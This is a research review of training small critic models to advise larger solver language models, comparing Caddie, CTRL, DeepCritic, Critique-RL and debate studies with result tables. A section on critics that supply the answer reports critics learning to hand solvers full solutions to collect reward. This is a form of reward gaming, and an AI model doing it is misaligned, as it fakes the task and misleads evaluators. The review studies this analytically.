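Critics trained with one solver can help stronger ones, but the gains range from almost nothing to about 13 points, and some of them may not come from good criticism. In most of the experiments so far, the critics were prompted, not trained, and many of them objected to the wrong things. Training could teach a critic which remarks lead a solver to the right answer. But the critic has to learn this from one solver, and another may respond differently.

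### How a critic learns from a solver's success

Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, present a method called Caddie. They worked mainly with MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require two to four linked facts. The solver searches for passages, reads them and eventually answers. Both the solver and the critic started as copies of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. One round of training goes as follows:

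1. The solver starts on a question, and the procedure pauses it at a random point in its first ten steps.
2. The critic reads everything the solver has done so far and writes 16 different critiques, each with an analysis and advice about what to do next.
3. The solver continues from the same point 16 times, once after each critique, until it answers.
4. Each critique earns a reward R of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
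5. The critic becomes more likely to write critiques like those that beat the group's average, and less likely to write the others. The solver never changes.

For the comparison in the last step, each critique gets a score of

(R − μ)/σ,

where μ is the average reward in the group and σ is its standard deviation. If four of the 16 critiques lead to right answers, μ is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so each of those four scores +1.73 and each of the rest scores −0.58. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, there is nothing to learn and the procedure discards the group. Comparing critiques of the same unfinished attempt also stops the critic from getting credit for easy questions.

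The method doesn't require anyone to label critiques as valid or mistaken, so it is practical for tasks where it is hard to tell whether a single step was right. For example, a search may find nothing but still rule something out.

### Why the reward contains the solver's habits

A critique's expected reward is the probability that the solver used in training succeeds after reading it. Whether the critique is true affects the reward only by changing that probability.

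Suppose the solver used in training acts on a precise objection only 30% of the time, but has an 80% chance of success when it does. It follows a blunt order to start again 90% of the time, but then has only a 50% chance of success. If it has a 20% chance whenever it ignores the critic, its overall success rate is 38% with the objection and 47% with the order, so training favours the order. A solver that acted on both 90% of the time would succeed in 74% of cases with the objection and 47% with the order.

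The mix of right and wrong first answers affects the reward too. Xi, Huang and colleagues (*Critique-RL*, 2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter critic on grade-school maths problems, with a reward for a right answer after revision. The critic became too cautious, so the solver changed fewer right answers to wrong ones but hardly got better at correcting wrong ones. They then tried a reward of 1 for a corrected answer and only 0.2 for a right answer that stayed right. The critic trained this way encouraged changes, and the solver corrected more answers but kept making right ones wrong.

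Neither reward taught the critic to reliably tell right answers from wrong ones, so Xi and colleagues first trained it on the accuracy of its verdicts, then added the reward for the solver's success. On MATH, a set of competition problems, their critic raised a 3B solver's accuracy from 36.9% to 48.6%. Two methods that relied on the solver's success alone reached 44.5% and 46.1%.

Polezhaev and colleagues found that a critic can become much less helpful once its training solver improves. They trained the 4B solver itself on MuSiQue questions with supplied passages, which raised its accuracy from 21.6% to 49.7%. The critic trained with the original solver had added 25.3 points to that solver's accuracy, but it added only 2.0 points to the improved solver's. A new critic trained with the improved solver added 13.9 points. Much of the old critic's advice had apparently made up for weaknesses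 the solver no longer had.

A stronger solver may also lack those weaknesses, in which case the critic would help it little. But the result did not hold for questions that required the solver to search Wikipedia. On those questions, the critic from the original solver added 4.8 points to the improved solver, and the new critic added 3.7.

Pausing the solver at random points during training may help a critic work with other solvers. Polezhaev and colleagues also tried training a critic only at points where the solver asked for advice. That critic did about as well with the solver it trained with but less consistently with others, possibly because different solvers ask at different moments.

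### A 4B critic for larger solvers

The main transfer test paired the critics with three models not used in their training: Qwen3-30B-A3B, Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi K3 (from the Chinese company Moonshot AI). Without a critic, all three scored higher than Qwen3-4B. The test had two versions, each with its own critic. In one, the solver searched 20 passages supplied with each question, and in the other it searched Wikipedia. The scores below are averages over 200 questions with eight attempts at each.

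| Solver | Alone | Untrained 4B critic | Untrained Kimi K3 critic | Trained 4B critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Supplied passages** | | | | |
| Qwen3-4B (training solver) | 21.56% | 23.25% | 29.13% | 46.88% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.44% | 34.75% | 36.00% | 41.63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.63% | 45.31% | 41.13% | 55.94% |
| Kimi K3 | 38.56% | 34.44% | 30.19% | 51.00% |
| **Wikipedia** | | | | |
| Qwen3-4B (training solver) | 10.38% | 16.06% | 19.19% | 21.13% |
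| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 19.94% | 20.50% | 20.06% | 20.75% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.69% | 23.69% | 21.44% | 27.50% |
| Kimi K3 | 20.06% | 19.75% | 18.75% | 26.25% |

With supplied passages, the trained critic raised every larger solver's score by 9 to 13 points. With Wikipedia, only Kimi K3 clearly benefited. The other two gained 0.81 points each, far less than the uncertainty in the scores.

The untrained 4B critic serves as a control because it had the same size, instructions and opportunities to comment as the trained one. It lowered Kimi K3's score with supplied passages by 4 points, so pausing for advice does not explain the trained critic's benefit. Advice from another copy of Kimi K3 lowered the score by 8 points, although the same critic had raised the 4B solver's score by nearly 8. Advice that helps a weak solver can evidently distract a strong one, unless the critic has learned when to give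 it.

The control can't show whether the trained critic got better at finding faults or learned a simpler trick. An answer in this test counts only if it matches a reference answer almost word for word, and the whole attempt has to fit in about 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). These restrictions may partly explain the odd result that Kimi K3 scored lower than Qwen3.8-27B. A critic could therefore raise scores by getting the solver to answer briefly and before it reached the token limit. Comparing the trained critic with a fixed reminder to answer this way would have helped rule this out.

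It is also unclear whether the critic was still the weaker model after training. After training on MuSiQue, the 4B solver scored 49.7% with supplied passages, higher than either Kimi K3 or Qwen3.8-27B alone. The critic trained on the same kind of questions for 2,000 steps, so it too may have become better at them than the larger models. On Wikipedia questions, the trained 4B solver scored only 19.7%, below Qwen3.8-27B and about level with Kimi K3, and the critic helped the larger models less on these questions. Polezhaev and colleagues don't report how well the trained critics answer questions on their own.

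### Advice on unfamiliar tasks

Polezhaev and colleagues also tested the critics on tasks they had not trained on. They used 64 DeepDive questions, which require web searches, and 60 simulated customer service tasks from τ³-bench, 40 for a shop and 20 for an airline. Here are the results for Qwen3.8-27B.

| Critic | DeepDive | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 50.3% | 74.4% |
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 46.1% | 53.8% | 74.4% |
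| Untrained Kimi K3 | 41.8% | 59.7% | 62.5% |
| 4B, trained with supplied passages | 44.5% | 59.1% | 75.6% |
| 4B, trained with Wikipedia | 49.8% | 58.1% | 78.1% |

The trained critics added about 8 points on the retail tasks, which is the best evidence that they learned something more general than how to answer MuSiQue questions. However, the untrained Kimi K3 critic did slightly better on those tasks. The other gains are small. The best airline result was six more successes in 160 attempts, and one of the two trained critics lowered the DeepDive score by 4 points.

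In all these tests, the solver decided when to ask the critic for advice. It could ask up to three times per task and usually asked once. Its instructions encouraged it to ask. The MuSiQue instructions described the critic as "a very important tool", which may have made the solver more willing to follow the advice.

The same critic could help or harm the solver depending on when it gave advice. In separate runs with supplied passages, the 4B solver received advice at a fixed step. Its accuracy was 17.8% with advice at the third step and 30.9% with advice at the fourth, compared with 21.6% without a critic.

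Solvers of different sizes benefited from different advice on DeepDive. The 4B solver tended to stop before it had enough evidence, and suggestions about what to search for helped it most. Qwen3.8-27B tended to keep searching after it had found the answer, and being told to answer helped it most. This is encouraging for transfer, because a critic that had only learned to correct the small solver for stopping too early would have told the larger one to search even more.

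As with the notes in Opera, though, these comparisons don't prove that the advice caused the difference. The critic is likely to recommend answering when the solver has already found good evidence, and such attempts are more likely to succeed even without the advice.

### Earlier trained critics

Three papers from 2025 had already paired trained critics with stronger solvers, with mixed results. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic for programming with a method called CTRL. Both the critic and its training solver were Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The critic learned first from critiques written with the help of test results, then from whether the solver succeeded. They then paired the critic with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

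In *DeepCritic*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead rewarded a 7B mathematics critic for correctly finding the first wrong step in a solution, so the reward didn't depend on any solver's habits. They tested the critic with Qwen2.5-72B, which revised only the solutions that the critic judged wrong. Xi and colleagues also tested their 7B critic with Qwen2.5-72B. In their main experiments, they trained each critic with a solver of the same size, but they don't say which solver they used to train the critic in this test.

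In the table, the control for CTRL and DeepCritic is the untrained critic. For Critique-RL, it is a critic trained only to imitate example critiques.

| Critic | Stronger solver | Test | Solver alone | With control critic | With trained critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL, 32B | GPT-4o | CodeContests | 20.61% | 20.24% | 23.03% |
| CTRL, 32B | GPT-4o | LiveCodeBench | 32.32% | 35.36% | 33.39% |
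| CTRL, 32B | GPT-4o | MBPP+ | 77.67% | 76.67% | 77.83% |
| DeepCritic, 7B | Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 | 77.00% | 76.20% | 82.00% |
| DeepCritic, 7B | Qwen2.5-72B | AIME 2024–25 | 11.67% | 13.33% | 15.00% |
| Critique-RL, 7B | Qwen2.5-72B | MATH-500 | 79.14% | 79.20% | 80.34% |
| Critique-RL, 7B | Qwen2.5-72B | TheoremQA | 21.38% | 21.63% | 23.50% |

CTRL's critic was clearly weaker than GPT-4o only on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, where the critic alone solved 7.9%. It also helped GPT-4o most there, and GPT-4o solved 25.5% with five rounds of criticism. On LiveCodeBench, however, GPT-4o did better with the untrained critic than with the trained one.

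Even the CodeContests gain depended on GPT-4o's low accuracy. After one round of criticism, GPT-4o had repaired about 6% of its wrong programs and broken about 12% of its right ones. Its accuracy still rose because it had nearly four wrong programs for every right one. At the same rates, a solver that started at 50% accuracy would have lost about 3 percentage points.

DeepCritic's 5-point gain on MATH500 is the largest in the table. Qwen2.5-72B corrected about 30% of its wrong answers there and changed less than 3% of its right answers to wrong ones. The AIME gain is only two problems out of 60, and the untrained critic already produced a gain of one. But the 7B critic had more to draw on than a 7B model's knowledge, because before reinforcement learning it was trained on 4,500 critiques written by Qwen2.5-72B, the same model it later criticised.

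Critique-RL's gains with Qwen2.5-72B were small, at 1.2 and 2.1 points. Another of its tests shows that gains from a second attempt can easily be mistaken for gains from good criticism. The solver was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is the same size as the critic but much better at mathematics. On TheoremQA, a set of questions that draw on theorems from several sciences, the solver's accuracy rose from 21.6% to 30.4% with the Critique-RL critic, and to between 29.0% and 29.8% with three critics trained by other methods.

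Those three critics gave correct verdicts on only 21% to 24% of the answers. A critic that approved everything would have scored 21.6%, so they probably approved almost every answer. The solver still gained 7 to 8 points, most likely because it revised its answers regardless of the verdict. It gained only about 1 point more with the Critique-RL critic, whose verdicts were right 51% of the time.

A critic can also give accurate verdicts without improving the answers much. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained a 14B critic by imitation, which raised the share of its verdicts that were correct on 2025 AIME problems from 51.8% to 80.6%. Its 14B solver's accuracy after revision was 15.0%, up from 14.4%. The critiques often located an error but gave no usable advice about fixing it.

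The critic then received rewards both for correct verdicts and for the solver's success after revising a wrong answer, and the solver's accuracy rose to 21.2%. With the same amount of training on verdicts alone, it reached 19.6%, so rewarding the solver's success contributed only a small part of the gain. RefCritic also improved the results of stronger solvers, including Alibaba's QwQ, but only by discarding answers it judged wrong before a majority vote. None of those solvers read a critique, so the test doesn't show whether they would have accepted one.

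### Advisors for frontier models and coding agents

In *How to Train Your Advisor*, Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) proposed training a small advisor with a low-cost model and then using it with an expensive frontier model. The advisor writes guidance for each task and is rewarded when the model given that guidance succeeds. Training requires only sending that model text and receiving its answers, so the model's parameters can be secret. Polezhaev and colleagues report that advisors trained this way did transfer to frontier models.

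The advisor may give its guidance before the solver has written anything. Such guidance is closer to extra instructions than to a critique, so a gain from it is little evidence of whether the solver can tell a valid critique from a mistaken one.

In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained small critics for larger coding agents without using the agents' success as a reward. The critics learned from Claude Opus 4.6, first by imitating it and then from pairs of critiques that a model had ranked. They raised six coding agents' solve rates by 5.6% to 16.0% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs and feature requests. The training data also worked across programming languages.

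The reward didn't involve any particular solver, so these critics could not have learned one solver's habits from it. But they had learned from a strong proprietary model, so the result shows that a small model can pass on advice in the style of a strong one. It doesn't show that a weak model can discover useful criticism for itself. It's also unclear exactly how the critics helped, because the agents solved more problems but did not always submit fewer empty solutions or get stuck in fewer loops.

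### When the critic supplies the answer

If a critic is rewarded when the solver succeeds, its most reliable strategy may be to solve the task itself and let the solver copy the solution. Good advice still leaves the solver with work to do, so the solver might succeed only 70% of the time. If the solver always copies a correct solution, it succeeds every time, so training favours giving solutions over giving advice.

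When Polezhaev and colleagues trained critics on mathematical reasoning, the critics increasingly wrote out solutions that the solver could simply follow after a few hundred training steps. In the extreme case, where the solver always copies, the critic's expected reward equals the probability that its own solution is right. The critic is then learning to solve problems, so its success is not evidence that it can criticise.

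Copying should be less of a concern when the critic is weaker than the solver. A strong solver that copied a weak critic's answers would usually do worse, so if it improves, that is some evidence that the critic is offering real criticism. This argument fails if the critic, though smaller, is better at solving the problems.

DeepCritic's experiments include such a case. As an extra comparison, Yang and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B as a critic for Qwen2.5-72B. They told it to stop at the first wrong step, but it frequently carried on and produced the correct answer. Qwen2.5-72B then reached 83.4% on MATH500, compared with 82.0% after DeepCritic's critiques. The result looks like a triumph for a small critic over a model ten times its size. But in the tests by Xi and colleagues, the small model scored 84.6% alone on the same benchmark and Qwen2.5-72B only 79.1%. (Yang and colleagues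 recognised the problem and reported this result separately.)

Search tasks make copying harder early in an attempt, when neither model has seen the evidence, but it can still happen later. In one DeepDive example, the solver had already found the academic paper that the question asked about. The untrained critic told the solver to check an author's affiliation, and the solver used up its remaining budget without giving a valid title. The trained Caddie critic told it to return the paper's exact title, which was better advice but also gave it the answer. In several customer-service examples, the critic likewise spelled out the exact action to take, even though its role was to advise.

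Researchers could measure how much this matters by deleting final answers from the critiques and testing the solver again. They could also have the trained critic attempt the tasks alone. *Steer, Don't Solve* reduces the risk by training its critics only on high-level critiques, which contain no finished code to copy.

### Errors that a stronger solver has left

Stronger solvers usually have fewer errors to fix, so the table below shows each gain divided by the solver's initial error rate. This gives the share of errors removed, after subtracting any new ones.

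| Critic and test | Solver | Alone | Gain in points | Net share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caddie, MuSiQue with passages | Qwen3-4B | 21.6% | 25.3 | 32.3% |
| | Kimi K3 | 38.6% | 12.4 | 20.2% |
| | Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6% | 9.3 | 17.4% |
| CTRL, CodeContests | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.9% | 3.9 | 4.2% |
| | GPT-4o | 20.6% | 2.4 | 3.0% |
| Critique-RL, TheoremQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 19.4% | 2.0 | 2.5% |
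| | Qwen2.5-72B | 21.4% | 2.1 | 2.7% |
| DeepCritic, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B | 74.0% | 3.2 | 12.3% |
| | Qwen2.5-72B | 77.0% | 5.0 | 21.7% |

Caddie's gains are smaller with stronger solvers partly because those solvers make fewer errors to fix. But the critic also removed a smaller share of their errors, about a fifth for Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B compared with nearly a third for its training solver. Having fewer errors to fix explains even less of the Wikipedia results, where Qwen3.8-27B got 73% of questions wrong but the critic removed only about 1% of those errors.

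The stronger solver's remaining errors may be harder for a small critic to diagnose, or the critic's advice may better suit the solver it was trained with. When Polezhaev and colleagues improved the 4B solver, a new critic of the same size could still find plenty to correct, so the errors had not simply become too hard for a 4B model. This suggests that the match between critic and solver matters, at least with supplied passages.

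DeepCritic shows the opposite pattern, with the larger solver gaining more from the same critic. This may be because the critic was trained to find faults and its reward didn't involve a solver, so any solver could use its advice and a stronger one could use it better. But the example critiques came from Qwen2.5-72B, so the critic may also have learned to explain errors in a way that suited that model.

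## Does a critic's effect depend more on the solver's receptiveness or on the critique's quality?

A critic's effect depends on both the solver's receptiveness and the critique's quality, because a solver benefits only if the critique is useful and the solver acts on it. Which factor matters more depends on how much each varies among the models being compared. The two most relevant studies seem to disagree, but they varied the two factors by very different amounts.

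### Splitting recovery and corruption

The recovery rate W and the corruption rate Q each combine something about the critic with something about the solver. Suppose the critic writes valid critiques of a share v of the wrong answers and mistaken critiques of a share m of the right ones. If the solver accepts a share a of the valid critiques and a share b of the mistaken ones, then

W = va and Q = mb,

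and with initial accuracy A,

change in accuracy = (1 − A)va − Amb.

A receptive solver has a high a and a high b. A selective solver has an a well above its b.

If a solver starts with 80 right answers out of 100, and a critic writes valid critiques of half the wrong answers and mistaken critiques of a fifth of the right ones, the solver receives 10 valid critiques and 16 mistaken ones.

| Solver | Valid critiques accepted | Mistaken critiques accepted | Answers repaired | Answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
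|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous | 60% | 30% | 6 | 4.8 | +1.2 points |
| Dismissive | 20% | 5% | 2 | 0.8 | +1.2 points |
| Selective | 60% | 5% | 6 | 0.8 | +5.2 points |

A net score can't distinguish the credulous solver from the dismissive one, although they need opposite remedies. A critic that made half as many mistaken critiques would add 2.4 points for the credulous solver but only 0.4 for the dismissive one. An experimenter who tested better critics only on the dismissive solver might conclude that critique quality hardly matters.

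The formula leaves out changes that no critique prompted. For example, when Aneesh and colleagues told their chemistry model that its answer was correct, it still changed about 2% to 3% of its right answers.

The formula also assumes that a solver that accepts a valid critique always fixes its answer, which is often false. Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, followed the answers that five models changed during debates and self-review. Depending on the model and the test, 53% to 94% of the new answers were wrong. Those changes followed a peer's answer or a request to review, so the failure rate after a valid critique may be much lower. But the recovery rate needs a third factor, e, for the share of accepted valid critiques that the solver manages to carry out:

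W = vae.

If e were 50% in the example, the credulous solver would lose 1.8 points and the dismissive one would gain 0.2. A low e reduces only the gains, because changing a right answer to a wrong one takes no skill.

### Larger critics and larger solvers

In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) directly compared the roles of the critic and the solver. They used 1,000 tasks from WritingBench, which asks for stories, reports and other long texts. The tasks have no single right answer, so an automatic evaluator scored each text before and after revision.

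One set of comparisons used the same draft and solver but replaced a small critic with a larger one. The other used the same draft and critique but replaced a small solver with a larger one. A judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, rated the quality of each critique without seeing the revision. It separately rated adherence, meaning how fully the revision carried out the critique. The table shows how much each replacement changed these ratings and the gain from revision, all on ten-point scales.

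| Replacement | Kept the same | Critique quality | Adherence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 critic, 8B → 32B | Qwen3-4B solver | +0.17 | −0.17 | +0.06 |
| Qwen3 critic, 8B → 32B | Qwen3-8B solver | +0.13 | −0.22 | +0.09 |
| Qwen3 critic, 8B → 32B | Qwen3-32B solver | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Llama critic, 8B → 70B | Llama 3B solver | +0.32 | +0.04 | +0.13 |
| Llama critic, 8B → 70B | Llama 8B solver | +0.33 | +0.01 | +0.15 |
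| Qwen3 solver, 4B → 32B | Qwen3-32B critique | none | +1.30 | +0.38 |
| Qwen3 solver, 8B → 32B | Qwen3-32B critique | none | +1.00 | +0.31 |
| Llama solver, 3B → 70B | Llama 70B critique | none | +1.76 | +0.56 |
| Llama solver, 8B → 70B | Llama 70B critique | none | +1.09 | +0.32 |

Using a larger solver increased the gain from critiques far more than using a larger critic did. The table supports Kim and colleagues' conclusion that a critique's usefulness depends on the solver that has to act on it, but it doesn't show that receptiveness matters several times as much as critique quality.

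A critic with four to nine times as many parameters earned quality ratings only 0.10 to 0.33 points higher. Dividing each gain by the change in rating gives a fairer comparison. A one-point rise in critique quality would correspond to a gain of 0.17 to 0.71 points, and a one-point rise in adherence to a gain of about 0.3. This calculation is rough because the judge may not use the two scales in the same way, but it gives no reason to think that quality matters less than adherence. The experiment mainly shows that a larger critic doesn't necessarily write much better critiques.

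The solvers also differed in writing ability, not just in willingness to accept criticism. The small solver had written the draft, so the large solver was revising a weaker model's work and could probably have improved it without any critique. Kim and colleagues did not have solvers of each size revise the draft without a critique, so an unknown part of the 0.31 to 0.56 points comes from better writing.

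The comparisons that replaced the solver never used a critic smaller than the solver. The only weaker critic in the table is Qwen3-8B, paired with the Qwen3-32B solver. Replacing that critic with a 32B one added only 0.02 points. If the solver was already gaining a lot from the 8B critic, the weaker critic was nearly as useful as the stronger one, but the published difference doesn't show how much the solver was gaining.

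### When a critique asks for too much

Two of the larger critics lowered adherence even though their critiques received higher ratings. Kim and colleagues suggest that some critiques require more than the solver can do. In one example, Qwen3-8B wrote a martial-arts story in which calligraphy was supposed to shape the plot. A critique from another copy of Qwen3-8B listed a few separate additions, such as a former rival and a bigger role for the mentor, and the solver made most of them. The critique from Qwen3-32B required reworking the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax, the ending and the dialogue so that they fitted together. The judge rated that critique higher (9.00 against 8.33), but the solver carried out only isolated parts of it, and adherence was 3.50, compared with 8.75 for the simpler critique.

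In another example, the larger critic's feedback was that a report on quantum computing should cite recent studies by name. The solver had no way to look them up and added citations with little support.

Kim and colleagues picked four such cases because adherence had fallen, so the examples can't show how common the problem is. In each case the solver tried to follow the critique and couldn't, which is a low e rather than a low a, so low adherence doesn't always mean that the solver dismissed the critique. An ambitious critique also has more parts to carry out, so a solver that makes the same number of changes as it would for a simpler critique will get a lower adherence score.

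### Much weaker critics, with a control

In *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026) test both of the missing conditions, critics far smaller than the solver and revision without a critique. One model wrote an answer, a second criticised it and a third revised it. They varied the size of one model at a time, from Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-32B, and kept the other two at 32B.

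In the table below, the first two columns of figures show the gap in percentage points between the best and worst sizes. The last column shows how much a 0.6B critic added compared with revision without a critique. It has two figures because Yang, Harris and colleagues averaged once over writer sizes and once over reviser sizes.

| Task | Gap across critic sizes | Gap across reviser sizes | Gain from a 0.6B critic |
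|---|---|---|---|
| Planning meetings | 9.0 | 32.0 | 9.7 / 10.3 |
| Summarising news | 8.0 | 23.4 | 4.6 / 5.2 |
| Logic-grid puzzles | 3.9 | 13.4 | 8.0 / 7.9 |
| Speeding up programs | 4.0 | 50.0 | 9.0 / 11.1 |

On three of the four tasks, adding a tiny critic where there had been none made a bigger difference than going from the smallest critic to the largest. The reviser was always the 32B model in the comparisons between a tiny critic and none, so these are also some of the clearest gains from a weak critic beyond a second pass, although the reviser was often correcting a smaller model's answer rather than its own. It is less clear what the critiques contributed, because Yang, Harris and colleagues did not test a generic critique. Even a vague prompt to look for errors might have produced some of the gain.

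They also graded a sample of critiques by hand. On the logic puzzles, 64% of the 0.6B critic's critiques and 70% of the 32B critic's were not misleading. The larger critic found more errors but was seldom right where the smaller one was wrong. As in the WritingBench experiment, critic size had little effect partly because it changed the critiques so little.

Reviser size has a large effect partly because small revisers damaged good answers. Yang, Harris and colleagues examined 50 cases in which the 0.6B reviser had made a 32B model's answer worse. In 41 of them, the critique was not misleading, but the reviser spoiled correct parts of the answer while trying to apply it. This again suggests that the small reviser was unable, rather than unwilling, to use the critique.

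The other nine critiques were misleading. The 0.6B reviser followed them, while the 32B reviser ignored them and left the answer unchanged. This does not establish that large models reject bad criticism, because the sample of 50 included only cases in which the 32B reviser had done better than the small one. It therefore excluded any case in which both models followed a misleading critique to an equally bad result.

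### Changing the critique but not the solver

A better way to test whether quality matters is to change the critique drastically and keep the solver the same. Kim and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B as the solver. They also started from Qwen3-8B for their main critic, which they trained with a reward called TAIScore. A judge model reads the task, draft, critique and revision, and gives a high score only if the critique identified a real weakness, the solver acted on it and that aspect of the text improved.

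The drafts scored 72.33 out of 100 before revision.

| What the solver received | Gain |
|---|---|
| No critique | +0.97 |
| The same general advice for every draft | +1.01 |
| The trained critic's critique of a different draft | +0.55 |
| An untrained GPT-OSS-120B critic's critique | +1.49 |
| The trained critic's critique of this draft | +2.78 |

A second pass alone would have produced about a third of the 2.78-point gain. A critique of a different draft, from the same critic and in the same style, produced a gain of only 0.55 points, less than a second pass without a critique, so most of the remaining gain must come from comments that fit the draft. The solver's general receptiveness was constant here, and only the content of the critique changed. Kimi K3 improved with a trained 4B critic and got worse with an untrained one, and Phi-4 did better on GPQA with the best weak critiques than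 with the worst, so quality can matter a great deal when it varies substantially.

But "quality" may partly be how well a critique suits one solver, since the reward depended on how Qwen3-8B used each critique. To test this, Kim and colleagues trained two more critics from the same starting point, one with Qwen3-4B as the solver and one with Llama 3.2 3B. They had Qwen3-8B revise drafts with each critic's help, trained it to prefer the better revisions, and then scored the first drafts it wrote after training.

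| Critic that guided the revisions | Gain in Qwen3-8B's first drafts |
|---|---|
| Trained with Qwen3-8B | +3.63 |
| Trained with Qwen3-4B | +2.75 |
| Trained with Llama 3.2 3B | +2.29 |
| Trained for critique quality alone | +2.85 |
| Untrained GPT-OSS-120B | +3.08 |

Critics trained with the weaker solvers kept 63% to 76% of the matched critic's benefit. They did no better than a critic trained without regard to any solver, and worse than the large untrained one. So teaching a critic what a particular solver can use seems to pay off mainly with that solver. (The test measures what Qwen3-8B learned from its revisions, so it is only indirect evidence of how it would respond to each critic in a single exchange.)

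### Receptiveness isn't fixed either

A solver's acceptance rates can change even when the models stay the same. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of solving 4,181 olympiad-level mathematics problems, using GPT-OSS-120B for every role. In the first, a planner, a solver and a reviewer worked in sequence. In the second, three copies of the model discussed a shared answer and had to approve it unanimously.

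| | Separate reviewer | Open discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings that pointed to a real error | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Useful critiques that changed the answer | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| False alarms that changed a right answer | 8% | 29% |
| Final accuracy | 85.2% | 89.2% |

The second and third rows are close to a and b in the acceptance formula. The reviewer's warnings were more reliable, but the solver usually kept its answer, and the system did worse. The copies in the discussion were far more receptive to both good and bad criticism, and they scored 4 points higher.

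This comparison doesn't isolate receptiveness, because the two systems differ in many ways. Under the unanimity rule, a single objecting copy could block an answer, so some of the changes reflect the rule rather than persuasion. Still, the same model acted on a third of useful critiques in one system and nearly all of them in the other, so an acceptance rate measured in one setup may be a poor guide to how the same solver behaves in another.

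### Peer advantage and reception in debates

Kim and colleagues found that the solver accounted for most of the difference, but Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, found that the other model did. They ran debates between two copies of a solver and one different model, the peer. All three answered a question, read one another's full answers and answered again. In the control, all three debaters were copies of the solver, so subtracting the control result removes the effect of answering again after reading answers from copies of the same model.

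Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues measured peer advantage and reception in nine pairings of a solver and a peer on mathematics problems. Peer advantage is the peer's accuracy minus the solver's, and it ranged from −9.7 to +36.0 points. Reception is the share of the solver's wrong answers that became right when the peer's initial answer was right, and it ranged from 15% to 83%. They then checked how well each measure explained the solver's gain after the first exchange, counting a negative advantage as zero.

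| Explanation | Share of the variance in gain explained |
|---|---|
| Peer advantage alone | 78% |
| Reception alone | 15% |
| Peer advantage × reception | 99.5% |

The result fits the idea that the solver's gain is the product of what a peer offers and how much of it the solver takes up. But the 99.5% is weaker evidence than it looks because it follows partly from how the quantities are defined, as Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the peer solves every problem that the solver does, and some more. The peer's advantage is then the share of problems that only it got right, and reception is the share of those that the solver picks up. Multiplying the two gives the share of all problems that the solver corrected with the peer's help, which is nearly the same as the gain.

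The contrast between 78% and 99.5% also depends on a single pairing. Llama 3.2 1B picked up only 18% of the right answers from its much better peer, Gemma 2 2B, and gained 5 points on a test of just 100 questions. Without that pairing, peer advantage alone explains 99.25% of the variance, so reception can explain almost no more. Another pairing, Llama 3.1 70B with GPT-OSS-120B, gained 28 points, while no other gained more than 11. It accounts for about three-quarters of the variance across the nine pairings.

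In a more convincing follow-up experiment, Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues kept Qwen2.5-7B as the solver and replaced one stronger peer, Gemma 3 12B, with a still stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. The peer's advantage rose from 9.1 to 21.5 points, while reception stayed at about 61%. With reception steady, the solver's gain rose with the peer's advantage, from 7.9 to 16.9 points. Using the relation they had already fitted to the other pairings, the researchers had predicted gains of 6.6 and 15.1 points.

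### What solvers take from weaker peers

In three of the nine pairings, and in an extra test on 300 MuSiQue questions, the peer was less accurate than the solver. These cases are the closest to a weak critic with a strong solver. The table divides the disagreements by which model was right at first and shows how often the solver switched to a right answer or away from one.

| Solver and weaker peer | Test | Only peer right | Solver then became right | Only solver right | Solver then became wrong | Gain over control |
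|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5-7B | Hard MATH problems | 7.4% | 14.7% | 16.4% | 5.8% | +1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 | Hard MATH problems | 7.2% | 32.5% | 10.2% | 7.5% | −0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 3.1% | 36.9% | 8.6% | 5.7% | +0.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B, Qwen2.5-7B | MuSiQue | 10.7% | 62.5% | 21.8% | 23.7% | +1.2 |

All four solvers were selective, switching to a peer's correct answer more often than they abandoned a correct answer of their own. None gained much, because a weaker peer is right less often than the solver when they disagree.

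The two tests of Gemma with Qwen are a real version of the dismissive and credulous solvers in the worked example. On the MATH problems, Gemma took little from Qwen, good or bad. On MuSiQue it took a great deal of both. Compared with the control, Qwen raised Gemma's recovery rate by 9.67 points and its corruption rate by 9.25. Gemma had started with a little under half its answers right, so the two effects nearly cancelled, and the net gain was 1.17 points. (With one run of 300 questions, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −2.6 to +5.0.)

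Greater selectivity would have helped Gemma much more than greater receptiveness. If Gemma had accepted the same 62.5% of Qwen's right answers on MuSiQue but given up its own right answers only 5.8% of the time, as it did on the MATH problems, its net gain from these disagreements would have been 5.4 points instead of 1.5. If it had instead been as receptive to both right and wrong answers on the MATH problems as it was on MuSiQue, its net gain there would have risen only from 0.1 to 0.7 points.

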